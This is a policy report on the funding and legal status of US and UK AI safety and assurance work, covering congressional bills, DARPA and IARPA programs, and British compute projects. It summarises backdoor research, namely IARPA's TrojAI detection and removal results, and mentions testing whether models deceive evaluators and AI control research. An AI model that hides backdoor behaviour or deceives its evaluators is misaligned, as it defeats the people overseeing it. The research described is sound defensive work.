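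Obernolte thinks the amount is too low. He says the center needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has also told lawmakers that the center would benefit from more resources. In committee, Obernolte proposed an amendment for $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying it was not yet possible to know exactly how much the center needed. Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the right figure might be even higher, but he wanted to authorize the center in a way that "does not undermine future progress on the bill."

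Babin did not say what might undermine it. Since nobody on the committee voted against the bill, he probably meant members elsewhere in the House who oppose new spending. The sponsors seem to have accepted a low figure hoping to raise it before a floor vote.

Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have removed the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The cap could matter as much as the money, because a larger budget helps little if the center can't hire enough people who know how to test advanced models. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, withdrew an amendment on appropriations and the reimbursement of loans. She may have been thinking of the $10 million the center is borrowing from the Technology Modernization Fund.

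### The CREATE AI Act and the NAIRR's funding

NSF opened the NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers apply for computing time, datasets and software that few universities could afford on their own. Obernolte also sponsors the CREATE AI Act, which would make the program permanent. The committee approved the bill 29–0 in the same session. He told colleagues that as AI research needs more computing power, only large companies may be able to do it, behind closed doors.

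Interpretability researchers have a particular interest in the NAIRR because they need to run a model many times and record what happens inside it, which takes a lot of hardware when the model is large. But the program serves many fields, so its budget cannot be counted as AI safety funding.

At first, NSF ran the pilot largely from its existing budget, with computing that companies and other agencies contributed. The fiscal 2026 spending package included $30 million for the NAIRR, according to MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*. A federal task force had estimated in January 2023 that a full-scale program would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. The 2026 appropriation is 7 percent of that annual cost.

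The CREATE AI Act would give the NAIRR a permanent legal basis, but it would not close the gap by itself. The committee's summary gives no funding amount, and appropriators could keep the program at the size of a pilot for years.

Obernolte said the NAIRR would help researchers "develop safe and trustworthy AI", although NIST had been removing both terms from its consortium's documents. The committee also voted 35–0 for Lofgren's Workforce for AI Trust Act, which would have NSF fund fellowships and training for people who build and evaluate trustworthy AI. NSF had cancelled grants in parts of that field a year earlier. The unanimous votes suggest that Republicans on the committee objected to these terms less than the administration did, or that they cared more about the research than about what it was called.

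### The attempts of 2024

Congress had come close to writing both programs into law before. In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill by Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Todd Young to authorize what was then the AI Safety Institute. In September the House Science Committee approved an earlier bill by Obernolte to establish a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability". House members were thus already avoiding the word "safety" while Biden was president.

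The CREATE AI Act, introduced by Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat who has since left Congress, also cleared committee that year. Lofgren (2026) said in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* that it was "ready for the finish line last congress." On December 19, 2024, Republican Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced a more ambitious bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (U.S. Senate, 2024), which would have put a new office in the Commerce Department. It came too late to have any chance, because Congress ended two weeks later and Romney retired.

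All of these bills lapsed on January 3, 2025, without a floor vote. Bills that have not passed by the end of a two-year Congress expire and their sponsors have to start again, so lack of time is part of the explanation. Politics probably mattered too, at least for the center. Republicans had just won an election on a platform that included repealing Biden's AI order, and they had little reason to make one of its products permanent weeks before Trump took office. Politics explains the computing bill's failure less well, because the NAIRR had never attracted the same suspicion.

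Obernolte proposed a new plan in the next Congress. MeriTalk reports that it built on recommendations from a bipartisan House task force on AI that he had co-led. By then the center had continued under a new president, Trump, which made it easier for Republicans to support.

Congress could also assign model testing to another agency. In 2025 Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing of the most powerful models by a new Department of Energy program, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Under that approach, the NIST center might lose much of its purpose even if it were written into law.

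### The Great American AI Act and state laws

In early June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a much larger bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It combined the center and the NAIRR with safety rules for AI developers and would have authorized $100 million a year for the center in fiscal 2027 through 2029, five times the annual amount in Obernolte's separate bill.

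For three years, the draft would also have preempted, or overridden, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Companies generally want one national rule, while many safety advocates see state laws as the only binding rules they have. The sponsors offered each side something it wanted in return for accepting something it disliked.

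Industry, labor and civil society groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption of state laws a "non-starter". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of advanced AI, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode state laws so broadly.

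Safety advocates have another reason to be wary of this trade, because a federal law can override state laws without any further vote, but the $100 million a year would depend on three separate appropriations. The states could lose their rules while the center's funding stayed at $10 million. The sponsors could have reduced that risk by making preemption depend on the center's actual funding.

Committee leaders may have been thinking of the same problem when they advanced separate bills for the center and the NAIRR. On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues also introduced the draft's rules for developers as the FRONTIER Act. The post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the draft became a bill in only seven weeks.

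### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two competing proposals have appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so none keeps the compromise at the center of the June draft.

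| Proposal | Who would test models | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Government can block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |

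The July version of FRONTIER would have required a large developer to hire a licensed private organization to check its safety work, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. The center would have licensed these organizations and received their audits. A new government could cut the center's budget without stopping the testing, because developers would pay for it. But the testers would depend on fees from the companies they audit, so a weakened center might license lenient testers or fail to notice that they are lenient.

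The SAFE AI Act would rely much more on public money. Government evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it released them, and the government would need enough evaluators to cover several companies at once. A center with about $10 million a year would struggle to do that. If Congress passed the act without appropriating money for it, the center would be legally required to test models but wouldn't have enough people to do so.

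Supporters of private testing argue that Congress cannot simply pay the center to run the tests because "the tests don't exist yet," as the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* puts it. Licensing might encourage companies to invent them. But the lack of tests is also a reason to fund public research, since testing whether a model is deceiving its evaluators requires basic research that a private auditor may not want to fund. All three proposals would mainly regulate developers and would probably give university laboratories little new money.

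SAFE comes closest to addressing the concerns of alignment researchers. It would let the center limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. A new Congress or a reluctant secretary could weaken them before then.

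The White House has imposed some similar requirements without a statute. In a June 2 executive order, Trump said he did not intend to create mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department took one of several steps that together amounted to licensing, according to the Center for American Progress. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, much as FRONTIER would require. A later president could drop that requirement as quickly as Trump introduced it.

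### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The two narrow bills had the broadest support and cleared committee, but did not get a floor vote. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The broader proposals were at earlier stages:

- FRONTIER Act: the July version went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with the Science Committee also receiving it, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan published a summary of the revised version on November 19. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking.
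- SAFE AI Act: Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline on November 19, as Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced. It was a discussion draft in early December and the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.
- MONITOR Act: Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced its introduction on December 3, according to Targeted News Service.

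The narrow bills could also pass as part of the annual defense bill. Congress passes one nearly every year, and members often attach unrelated measures that would not get a vote of their own. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which Obernolte's bill would amend, became law that way. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for fiscal 2027 (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In early December, there was no clear sign that the final bill would include the center or the NAIRR.

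Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, will lapse, as the 2024 bills did. Democrats will then control Congress, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills under new committee chairs. A Democratic majority may want a stronger center than Obernolte proposed, but Trump could still veto the bill.

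## US defense and intelligence agencies as funders of AI assurance

Both parties in Congress tend to support defense spending, so researchers who lose funding from a civilian agency might expect steadier support from the military. The military funds some research on AI safety, usually under the name AI assurance, which means producing evidence that an AI system will behave as required. Sponsors include the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), its counterpart in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

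AI assurance work funded by US defense and intelligence agencies fared well through the 2025 change of president, but other Pentagon research did not. The difference seems to depend more on the subject of the research than on who paid for it.

### How DARPA and IARPA choose and end programs

A DARPA program manager is expected to invent new programs and may fund a proposal without peer review, whereas an NSF program officer generally inherits a program and chooses projects mainly by the rankings of outside reviewers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). The DARPA manager needs the agreement of an office director and the agency's director to start or stop a project. Projects usually last three to five years. The manager sets milestones in advance, and if a project falls behind, its money can go to another one.

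DARPA has about 100 program managers, who stay for three to five years, and about a quarter of them leave each year. At that rate, most of the managers working there when a new president takes office will be gone by the end of the term. The agency's director (Stephen Winchell since May 2025) can hire successors with other interests, so a new government can redirect DARPA without cancelling any programs. The government also has less reason to cancel a program that will end in a year or two anyway.

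DARPA has no laboratories of its own and works mainly through contracts with companies, universities and other organizations. IARPA follows the same model. DARPA can also use "other transactions", flexible agreements that are exempt from the government's procurement rules.

The government can normally end a contract for convenience, and Trump's order of August 2025 seeks to extend that power to grants. A DARPA contractor therefore has little legal protection if priorities change, and any advantage that defense research has over NSF grants must be political.

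### Assurance programs under Trump and Biden

The best-documented program is IARPA's TrojAI. IARPA announced it in February 2019, during Trump's first term, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022, under Biden. The aim was to determine whether a finished AI model contained a deliberately hidden backdoor, meaning harmful behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The second phase covered more kinds of AI and added methods for removing backdoors.

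*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the TrojAI program, was published a year into Trump's second term. One experiment tested whether a simple statistical probe of a language model's internal state could detect when a backdoor was active. The median score was 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But the researchers trained each probe on examples containing the trigger, which a real defender would not have. They also found no way to be certain that they had removed a backdoor completely, and they did not study models with more than seven billion parameters, which excluded the most advanced systems. Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI seemed to be "ending too soon", although other DARPA and IARPA programs were preparing to continue the work.

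DARPA's AI Quantified program tests whether mathematics can guarantee what an AI system will and won't be able to do. DARPA presented the program in May 2024, under Biden (DARPA, 2024). According to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025), the agency awarded a contract to the research institute SRI International on May 15, 2025, while NSF was cancelling grants every week. In December, the software company Kitware announced a $3.7 million contract under the program in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). DARPA's solicitation calls for "safe and responsible operation" of military AI, and the agency awarded contracts under that wording even though NIST had by then dropped similar terms.

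The newest program began under Trump. In June 2026 DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announced a joint effort with NSF, in collaboration with NIST's testing center, on three subjects:

- interpretability
- robustness against deliberate attack
- control, which includes groundwork for "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems"

Work on AI control is close to the center of alignment research, so the Trump administration was willing to sponsor alignment research once DARPA described it as a national security problem.

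AI Forge is still largely a plan, though. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities about their capabilities. A forum of universities, companies and officials is supposed to choose and fund the projects. DARPA intended to launch it in the summer of 2026 but in October still described it as upcoming.

Two older DARPA programs that began in Trump's first term also continued under Biden. Assured Autonomy funded research on keeping machine-learning systems within safe limits, and GARD on protecting AI from deceptive inputs.

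This is a good record for technical assurance, but it shows little about programs that managers considered and never proposed. Unlike NSF's terminated grants, the ideas that a DARPA manager dropped because a new director was not interested cannot be counted.

### DARPA's budget beside NSF's

DARPA's budget has grown much faster than NSF's. The table shows figures for selected years in billions of dollars. The DARPA figures for 2016, 2026 and 2027 come from archived and current copies of the agency's own web pages, those for 2019 and 2020 from AAU's *Defense FY20 Funding Table* (2019), and the one for 2021 from the Congressional Research Service.

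| Fiscal year | DARPA | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.87 | 7.46 |
| 2019 | 3.43 | 8.08 |
| 2020 | 3.46 | 8.28 |
| 2021 | 3.50 | 8.49 |
| 2026 | 4.32 | 8.75 |
| 2027 (request) | 5.04 | 3.96 |

Between 2016 and 2026, DARPA's budget rose by 51 percent, while NSF's rose by 17 percent, less than inflation. For 2027, Trump requested 17 percent more for DARPA and 55 percent less for NSF. Congress refused to cut NSF that deeply in 2026, so the changes in the two agencies' budgets are likely to differ less than Trump requested.

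DARPA's budget looks less steady over a longer period. After inflation, it fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2000, rose by 43 percent to a peak in 2005, and then declined by 11 percent by 2021. Most of the increase came under George W. Bush, but it coincided with the wars that followed the September 11 attacks, so the new president's effect is hard to separate from that of the wars. DARPA's name has also been disputed. The Clinton administration dropped "Defense" from it in 1993 and pushed the agency toward technologies with civilian uses. In 1996 Congress, by then under Republican control, restored the word by law.

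DARPA's funding is also a poor guide to funding for the rest of defense research. Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) reports that total defense spending would rise by 42 percent in 2027, while defense basic research would fall by 9 percent. The University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026) puts the cut to applied research at $1.07 billion, or 15 percent. Army applied research would fall by 40 percent. Defense One's *Budget would cut Pentagon research by one-third. Can industry compensate?* (2026) notes that the first Trump administration proposed a similar reduction for 2020. A university group whose safety work depends on an Army research office could therefore lose its funding even in a year of record defense spending.

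### The end of the Minerva program

The Minerva Research Initiative, which the Pentagon started in 2008 to fund unclassified social science at universities, is the clearest evidence that defense money is not resilient. The program was small, with $20 million to $22 million a year by 2020, according to a National Academies review cited in the Foundation for Freedom Online's *Former Pentagon Minerva Initiative Researcher Compares Conservative Narratives to Foreign Propaganda*. WGBH's *As the War on Terror Winds Down, the Pentagon Cuts Social Science* (2020) reported that the Pentagon tried to end Minerva that year, during Trump's first term. The program survived, and in August 2024, under Biden, it awarded $46.8 million to 19 projects, according to ScheerPost's *Trump Killed Public War Research* (2025).

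The Pentagon's funding for social science research lasted less than two months into Trump's second term. A Department of Defense funding notice had set February 28, 2025, as the deadline for full applications to the next round. A week later, the Pentagon announced in *Pentagon Makes Cuts To Prioritise Technologies For Future Battlefield* (2025) that it was scrapping its whole social science research portfolio. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department "does not do climate change crap." The cuts stopped 91 studies on subjects such as climate change, extremism and disinformation, according to *Pentagon abruptly ends all funding for social science research*, a news report reposted by douglas9 (2025).

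The Pentagon said it closed Minerva to concentrate on technologies with the most military impact. Some of Minerva's critics had long said that it fell somewhat short of its goals, so a government with no objection to its subjects might also have closed it. But Hegseth's comment was about a research subject, and NSF's terminations six weeks later also targeted disinformation research. *Save the Minerva Research Initiative* (Evans, 2025), written by an affected researcher, defended the program as a product of the failures around September 11. The political scientist Jason Lyall, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Pentagon Shutters Research Programs*, called the decision "harmful to U.S. national security". Minerva's supporters could make a national security argument as easily as DARPA can, but it did not prevent the program's closure.

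The experience of the Pentagon's Minerva program suggests that military sponsorship would not have protected the trustworthy-AI research that NSF cancelled. In 2025, a study of how fabricated images affect elections abroad would have been as vulnerable to cancellation at the Pentagon as at NSF.

### The Pentagon's testing office

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth made a second cut that bears directly on assurance by ordering a reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of major weapons before the military relies on them. The office does not fund AI safety research, but weapons increasingly contain AI. *The Pentagon is gutting the team that tests AI and weapons systems* (O'Donnell, 2025) describes the office as a main check on whether those systems are safe and effective.

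Hegseth said that the cuts would save $300 million a year and that the office's redundant work was slowing weapons deliveries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). The office's authorized civilian positions fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of weapons programs it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, for several reasons. Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programs, some in fields they did not know, and that the military was now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented flaws.

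Congress requires this office by law, and Hegseth respected that by ordering it to eliminate only functions that were redundant or not in the statute. The statute kept the testing office open but did not stop a new defense secretary from halving its civilian staff, which should worry supporters of the bills to write NIST's testing center into law.

IARPA's parent office also shrank. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced plans to cut its staff by more than 40 percent. It is unclear how much of that cut fell on IARPA. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Jay Clayton, who now runs both the parent office and the Super Intelligence Force, may allow AI companies to set up their own body for safety standards. Clayton's role could bring more attention to IARPA's AI work, but it could also pull the parent office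 toward industry policy.

### Limits imposed by Congress in 1969 and 2003

Defense research can also lose support without a change of government. In late 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, named after Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate. It barred the Pentagon from paying for research that had no direct or apparent relationship to a specific military function. Mansfield thought civilian agencies should fund basic science. Many university computer scientists depended on funding from DARPA (then called ARPA) and had to justify their work in military terms. Congress loosened the wording a year later, and NSF took over some of the projects the Pentagon dropped.

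If a future Congress or defense secretary decides that interpretability is not relevant enough to the military, researchers will need a civilian agency to fund them, but the administration has proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half. Defense money therefore works better as an addition to NSF funding than as a replacement for it.

In early 2003 Congress restricted the use of funds for Total Information Awareness, a DARPA program for finding terrorists by searching a very large database. Members of Congress and the American Civil Liberties Union said the program threatened Americans' privacy. Congress ended its funding that fall. Republicans held the White House and both chambers at the time. Parts of the work continued in classified programs.

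### What researchers give up

A military sponsor narrows the choice of subjects. Officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies and eight leading AI companies defined the research problems for AI Forge, according to DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026). The program's three subjects cover a large part of technical safety but leave out fairness and most questions about AI's effects on society. The projects are also short, lasting up to one year, with funding of $750,000 to $3 million or more each. A year may be enough to build a testing tool, but TrojAI ran for several years without solving how to remove backdoors.

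Military research can still help civilians. TrojAI's researchers found that ordinary models develop weaknesses by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that some methods for finding backdoors also help find these weaknesses.

Some of the AI assurance research funded by defense and intelligence agencies is open to outsiders. IARPA made TrojAI's datasets available to outside researchers, and NIST ran a public leaderboard for detection methods. For AI Forge, DARPA wants participants to share their results, preferably under open-source licenses. But DARPA also asked universities whether they could handle classified work, and which government terms, such as restrictions on publication, slow down their contracts. Those questions don't prove that AI Forge will restrict publication, but they suggest that a university should read the terms of each award before promising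 a doctoral student that the thesis can be public.

DARPA expects to limit the key staff on AI Forge projects to US citizens and permanent residents, which would prevent a professor on a work visa from leading one. Most of DARPA's money goes to industry. In 2020, universities received $668 million, or 18 percent of its research spending. That amount is less than a tenth of NSF's main research account in 2026.

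DARPA hopes that AI Forge will speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. Assurance research serves that goal when it shows that a system is reliable. When it shows that a system is too unreliable to use, someone in the Pentagon has to be willing to delay the system, and the office best placed to argue for a delay has lost half its civilian positions.

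## The UK computing projects shelved in 2024 and later revived

In early August 2024, four weeks after taking office, Britain's new Labour government shelved two computing projects worth £1.3 billion that the Conservatives had announced less than a year earlier. Ministers revived both in 2025 and promised more money in total. The larger one, a supercomputer in Edinburgh, should open in early 2028, two to three years later than first planned. The shelving probably caused about ten months of that delay.

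### What the Conservatives had promised

The £1.3 billion shelved in 2024 consisted of £800 million for an exascale supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), according to BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. An exascale computer can perform at least a billion billion calculations per second. Rishi Sunak's government chose Edinburgh in October 2023 to host Britain's first exascale computer, and the university said it would be 50 times faster than any computer then in the country. By the summer of 2024, the university had spent £31 million on a building for it.

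The AIRR is a group of supercomputers designed for AI. It began with Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge. The £500 million would have added to the £300 million the government had already committed to the program.

Neither project was mainly for AI safety research. The Edinburgh machine was for all of science, including climate modeling and drug discovery, and the AIRR is open to companies as well as universities.

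### The dispute over whether the money existed

The science department, DSIT, said the Conservatives had never put the £1.3 billion into their spending plans. It would still honor the other £300 million for the AIRR, which it had already distributed, according to the Scottish newspaper The Herald. Days earlier, Chancellor Rachel Reeves had announced a £22 billion gap in the public finances and asked departments to find £3.1 billion in savings.

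In November, Peter Kyle, the science secretary, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee (*Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024) that nobody had been able to show him a single DSIT document confirming the funding. He said he had not cut the Edinburgh program, because it "did not exist in the first place". According to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024), he said he had three choices: take the money from the rest of his budget, carry on as though the funding existed, or ask the Treasury for money it did not have.

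Andrew Griffith, the Conservatives' science spokesman, had already answered DSIT in August. He said officials had told ministers before the election that DSIT would probably underspend its budget that year. He also said the Conservatives had raised public research spending to a record £20 billion a year, and that both projects had benefited.

Neither point shows that the Treasury had allocated the £1.3 billion. An underspend is money left over from one year, and a supercomputer takes several years to buy and run. A record total for research doesn't show which projects it included. The Edinburgh project also appears never to have received final approval. Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2024) records that on July 25, 2024, a week before the shelving, the junior minister Feryal Clark told Parliament it was still "subject to HMG business case approvals". Clark was a Labour minister, but people in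 Edinburgh had the same understanding. John Womersley, an adviser to the university, said in Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation ‘is science’s HS2 moment’* (2024) that they knew the project "wasn't nailed down" but thought it would probably go ahead.

Kyle was therefore probably right about the money, but he exaggerated when he said the program did not exist. The government had publicly chosen a site, and a university had put up a building as a result. Labour also had more choice than Kyle implied. In the October 2024 budget, Reeves raised DSIT's research and development budget by 8.5 percent after inflation, and the following June she found up to £750 million for the Edinburgh machine. Even if the Conservatives had left no money for it, Labour decided in August 2024 not to provide any.

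### The revival in 2025

On May 29, 2025, Mark Parsons, director of Edinburgh's supercomputing center, EPCC, still had "no news" about the project, according to his slides for the Foundation for Science and Technology (2025). Less than two weeks later, Reeves confirmed the funding in the spending review. The UK government's *Scotland to host UK's national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment* also repeats Keir Starmer's promise that week of £1 billion to expand the AIRR twentyfold.

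| Project | Conservative promise | Labour's decision, August 2024 | Labour's promise, 2025 | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh supercomputer | £800 million | Shelved | Up to £750 million | Under construction |
| AIRR, first phase | £300 million | Continued | No change | In use |
| AIRR, expansion | £500 million | Shelved | Over £1 billion | The government plans to buy a large new system |

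The two sums for the Edinburgh computer are close, but they may not pay for the same machine. The £750 million has to cover construction, a reserve for unexpected costs and five years of operation, according to the National Audit Office's *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026). When the government announced this money, it also stopped calling the computer exascale and said the machine's size would depend on value for money.

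The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) gives a target of 420 AI exaflops for the AIRR by 2030, up from 21 in 2025. An AI exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second of the kind AI models use. The department planned to reach the target with new supercomputers and rented cloud computing.

The Edinburgh project has since survived another change of prime minister. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds most university research, began looking for a supplier at the end of July 2026, the month Andy Burnham replaced Starmer. EPCC (2026) expects to know the supplier in early 2027 and to open the service in the first quarter of 2028. Builders finished the steel frame of the computer's building in September, and Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, visited and signed a beam, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone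 on supercomputer build* (2026).

UKRI scheduled the existing national supercomputer, ARCHER2, to close in November 2026, more than a year before its replacement arrives, which will leave researchers without a national machine during the gap. Parsons called that decision inexplicable. UKRI is also funding smaller machines, including a £19.5 million expansion of Edinburgh's Cirrus, which may help some of ARCHER2's users.

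### How much delay the shelving caused

The original machine was due to go live in 2025, according to the trade publication DCD, and EPCC now expects a launch in early 2028. The change of government does not account for the whole delay.

The project was shelved for about ten months, from the start of August 2024 to June 11, 2025. Its planned opening is about 32 months after its revival. If Labour had approved the money in August 2024 and the work had then taken just as long, the computer would have opened around April 2027, still well over a year after the Conservatives' date. That earlier date looks unrealistic for a project that had no approved business case by the summer of 2024. Ten months could underestimate the delay if the team lost additional time restarting, or overestimate it if a Conservative government would also have struggled to find the money.

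Some of the delay came after the revival. In July 2025 DSIT still planned to open the machine in 2027. Computer Weekly's *UK falls behind on supercomputing amid slow investment, NAO warns* reports that the National Audit Office found that Britain's research funding had been too slow to replace aging supercomputers and that some business cases were "too optimistic".

Isambard-AI also ran late, although no government withdrew the project's funding. Under the grant terms in the University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description*, the system was expected to be complete by the end of September 2024 and research to begin that December. It formally launched in July 2025, though some researchers had been using AIRR chips for about six months by then.

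The delay to the AIRR's expansion is harder to estimate. Labour replaced the £500 million with a plan about twice as large after the same ten months. Researchers may therefore get more computing power than the Conservatives promised, but later.

### What safety researchers can use

Like the US National AI Research Resource, the AIRR gives safety researchers at universities hardware they could not otherwise afford. It matters more to them than the Edinburgh machine because it is specialized for AI. Safety was also one of its original purposes. Bristol's grant, which used Treasury money, was partly for research on "frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety".

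The AIRR allocates computing time in GPU hours. A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computing, and one GPU hour is the use of one GPU for an hour. The table converts the limits in three AIRR calls for proposals into the number of GPUs a project could run continuously.

| Call | GPU hours per project | Time limit | Chips running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| General route | 10,000 | 3 months | About 5 |
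| Early-stage work, preferably on the government's five missions | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months | About 11–34 |
| AI for science | 50,000–1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | About 6–320 |

Five chips for three months would let a doctoral student run many experiments on a small or medium-sized model that somebody else had trained. They would be far too few to train a large model from scratch and see how a dangerous behavior develops. The calls also provide no money, so the student's salary has to come from another grant.

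The largest allocations are for subjects other than AI safety. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* lists six priorities, including nuclear fusion, medical research and quantum technologies, but not safety. The government's Sovereign AI unit, which supports British AI companies and research, ran a separate call for fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, and defense and national security. A safety researcher could plausibly apply under fundamental research or national security, but would have to present the project in those terms and compete with people whose work fits those categories better.

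AISI, the government's own testing body, is the only safety organization with a guaranteed share of the AIRR. In the 2025 roadmap, DSIT promised it a dedicated portion for work such as evaluating advanced models, but did not specify its size. AISI decides how to use its computing time and could presumably share it with university partners. Academics who do not work with AISI have no reserved share in any of these calls.

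That will matter more as the machines approach capacity. An evaluation that the government published in November 2026 found that 43 universities had run 414 projects on the AIRR (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). It is unclear how many concerned safety. There was enough capacity for everyone during the period studied, but the evaluators warned that demand was starting to reach the system's limits, partly because Sovereign AI was giving computing time to start-ups.

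A separate government-commissioned study predicts that British demand for AI computing will grow roughly thirtyfold by 2031, which would outpace even a twentyfold expansion of the AIRR. The forecast warrants caution because its figures are hard to reconcile. It puts current demand at 33 billion GPU hours a year or more, with national programs meeting about 15 percent. That share would be some 5 billion hours a year, but Isambard-AI, with the roughly 5,300 chips in its original plan, could supply at most about 46 million.

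The chipmaker Nvidia has made a more specific promise to safety researchers than the government has. In October 2026 it pledged computing worth $250 million over five years for AI safety research in Britain, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). A new government could not easily cancel that pledge, but researchers would depend on a company that profits from the growth of AI.

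### Announced money and allocated money

Labour treated two parts of the AIRR differently in the same week, keeping the £300 million that DSIT had already distributed and shelving the £500 million that the Conservatives had only announced. Bristol and Edinburgh differed in the same way. In October 2023, the Treasury provided money for Bristol's computer under a written agreement, while Edinburgh's was only announced. The resulting grant for Bristol runs until December 2029.

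A university about to hire staff or put up a building should therefore ask for the grant letter first. But the case does not show that a Treasury allocation is enough by itself. Much of the £300 million had gone into grants and hardware, which are expensive to cancel. A new government could more easily take back money that the Treasury has allocated but nobody has committed to a supplier or a university.

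By this test, the AIRR's expansion is more secure than it was in 2024. Emran Mian, DSIT's top civil servant, told a Public Accounts Committee hearing in June, *Investment in research infrastructure* (2026), that the department had over £1 billion for the expansion in the current spending review period. Ministers can still change what the money buys. Mian said the next system would have to accommodate several kinds of chip so that British companies could supply some of them. That could help the chip industry, but safety researchers might have to rewrite software they had written for Nvidia's chips.

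Much of the spending is still to come. DSIT expected annual investment in the AIRR to rise to more than £300 million in 2029, and Britain must hold its next general election by August of that year.

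## The UK shift from AI safety to AI security

In the summer of 2024, Labour shelved Rishi Sunak's computing projects but kept the testing body he had founded, the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025, Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and said it would not focus on bias or free speech. AISI's planned budget then shrank slightly, but in October 2026 Andy Burnham's government promised it a large increase. Its research on how people might lose control of AI systems appears to have grown under the new name. No law establishes AISI, so ministers could make each of these decisions without new legislation.

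### Sunak's institute and Labour's new name

AISI began as a task force led by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. Sunak's government announced the task force in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. That November, around an international summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned it into a permanent institute within DSIT, the science department. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* set out plans to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, loss of human control and harms to society such as biased outputs. Ministers also planned to keep the institute's annual funding at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, if it could show that it still needed the money. That promise was not legally binding, and Labour could have dropped it as it dropped the computers.

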